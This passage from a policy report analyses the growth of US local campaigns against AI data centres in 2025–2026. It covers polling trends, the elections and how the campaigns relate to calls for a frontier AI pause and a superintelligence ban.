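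Campaigners have found allies in both parties. By the end of March 2026, politicians from both parties had proposed statewide moratoriums on data centres in 14 states. In August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused connections to the electricity grid until the state completed an audit. Steve Carra, a Republican state legislator in Michigan and a fierce critic of data centres, survived a primary in which groups connected to a utility company spent nearly $300,000 against him, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*.

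President Trump supports the industry and has said communities that refuse data centres will end up "backwards and poor". Even so, 54% of Republicans in Annenberg's summer survey opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 69% of Democrats. A Republican can agree with Trump that America must beat China at AI and still want the data centre built somewhere else. But the parties may be moving apart in some places. In Wisconsin, the share of Democrats who thought the costs outweighed the benefits rose from 56% to 85% between October 2025 and February 2026, while the share of Republicans rose only from 53% to 55%, according to figures Alberto collected.

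It is doubtful that these allies owe their seats to the issue. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won an Ohio Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", and Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted an immediate moratorium. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. But in a pre-election poll that let Wisconsin voters compare issues, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. In September, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections. Politicians can still respond to the issue without being sure that it will decide their races. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties hurrying to distance themselves from projects that their own leaders had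 courted.

### Whether campaigns led opinion or followed it

The order of events gives a partial answer. The table compares Data Center Watch's counts of opposition groups and disrupted projects with national polls on building a data centre locally.

| Period | Campaigns | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to early 2025 | 142 groups; $64 billion blocked or delayed over two years | Change Research, March 2025: 51% support, 26% oppose |
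| Rest of 2025 | 396 groups by December; at least $152 billion for the full year | Heatmap, August: 43% support, 42% oppose; Navigator Research, December: 36% support, 32% oppose |
| January to March 2026 | 833 groups; about $130 billion | Heatmap, February: 51% oppose; Gallup, March: 71% oppose |
| April to June 2026 | 843 groups; $68 billion | Change Research, April: about 25% support, 65% oppose |
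| June to August 2026 | New York's moratorium begins | Annenberg, June and July: 61% oppose; Heatmap, August: 75% oppose |

Local campaigners were stopping projects while the country as a whole was still favourable or undecided, so their early success did not depend on a hostile national public. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports that most voters polled in December 2025 by Navigator Research, a Democratic-leaning polling project, said they had heard little or nothing about new data centres.

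In early 2026 the number of groups opposing data centres doubled at about the same time as public opinion of data centres fell sharply, so either could have caused the other. In a January survey, 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centres said they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little (Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative* (2026)). News of the campaigns may have turned people against data centres, but people who live near a proposed site or already worry about their bills are also more likely to follow the news.

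The number of groups hardly grew after March, but opposition kept rising. By then the subject was in the national news and candidates' speeches, and electricity prices gave people a reason to pay attention. The November campaigns followed opinion more than they led it, giving people who already objected a way to act. The early campaigns may well have started the national argument, but to show that they changed minds, researchers would need to compare towns where a group had just formed with similar towns that had none.

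### How much of this is about AI

The best evidence comes from 1,241 people whom the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed twice, in late winter and again in summer 2026. Among them, opposition to a local data centre rose by 12.5 points. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell by 1.4 points, which could be chance. Growing fear of AI therefore cannot explain the rise in opposition.

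How often people use AI also makes little difference to whether they oppose data centres. In the summer survey, 64% of Americans who had not used AI in the past month opposed having one nearby, as did 60% of frequent users. The two groups differed much more in their views of AI itself, with 54% of non-users expecting it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users.

A steady dislike of AI could still make people quicker to believe bad news about data centres. Alberto sees the buildings as the physical form of an abstract anxiety about the technology. Some figures support this. Adults under 30 are the age group most pessimistic about AI's effect on the country and most opposed to local data centres, with 70% against them. In Navigator's December poll, voters who viewed AI favourably supported a local centre by 52% to 21%, a much wider margin than among voters overall.

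The AI Policy Institute came closest to testing this directly. In its June 2026 survey, respondents preferred a local ban to a data centre whose AI had no specific rules by 57% to 21%. When the centre's AI would be subject to safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the centre. The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers, but not water or electricity. So at least a third of the ban's supporters (19 of 57 percentage points) seemed willing to drop it in return for rules on AI.

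This result would be surprising if people cared only about their bills. But respondents may have taken "safety requirements" to include the safety of the site, or may have preferred the option that sounded more responsible. The institute also favours safeguards. A better experiment would offer some people a centre with AI safeguards and others a centre that paid for all its own power and water. If the second offer reduced support for a ban much more than the first, the opposition would be mainly about local costs.

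Navigator tested something similar to that second offer by giving voters an argument for building more data centres, followed by one of two replies. The reply that companies should protect consumers and the environment when they build, and pay their fair share, beat the argument by 44 points, while the reply that the country should slow or stop construction beat it by only 4. Russell and colleagues conducted this poll before opinion of data centres collapsed, so calls to stop may do better now. Still, many of the November measures were limits or temporary pauses, which voters with mild objections could support.

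Both surveys suggest that a large part of the opposition to data centres is conditional, like much of the support for a pause on frontier AI. Winning a vote on a data centre does not give campaigners a majority for a pause.

### Data centres, a pause and a superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to connect local anger to national AI policy, first with the March 2026 bill to halt data centre construction. In September he and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar named as a priority for the next Congress a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

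Sponsors in Congress give a campaign publicity and a specific bill to support. But passing a bill is harder than winning a zoning refusal, because it must get through both chambers and then reach a president who opposes slowing AI down. Local victories do not add up to a national pause either. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, facing delays at their largest sites, are now seeking smaller ones of 20 to 30 megawatts. Some of those would fit under the caps that voters approved in November.

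| | Data centre opposition | Frontier pause | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Bills, water, noise and land near home | Loss of control over AI; for many marchers, jobs and art | Human extinction, from systems that nobody has yet built |
| Venue | Planning boards, local ballots and state governments | Company heads, national governments and a possible treaty | Congress, through the Sanders–Casar bill, and a possible treaty |
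| Resources | More than 800 local groups, existing neighbourhood ties and some national help; far less money than the industry | Mostly volunteers; PauseAI has spent under $600,000 since 2023 | The Future of Life Institute's endowment, ControlAI's paid staff and sponsors in Congress |
| WUNC | Respectable, varied residents with one target; crowds that are large for a small town | Very committed hunger strikers; marches of hundreds with mixed complaints | Eminent signatories and a short common text; few crowds |
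| Technical argument | Mostly about power and water, and sometimes exaggerated; little about AI | Central for many organisers, less so for their allies | Central: nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people |
| Result | 40 of 41 ballot measures and a one-year halt in New York; national construction continues | No binding pause; some company heads have called for a slowdown | A bill before Congress, but no law |
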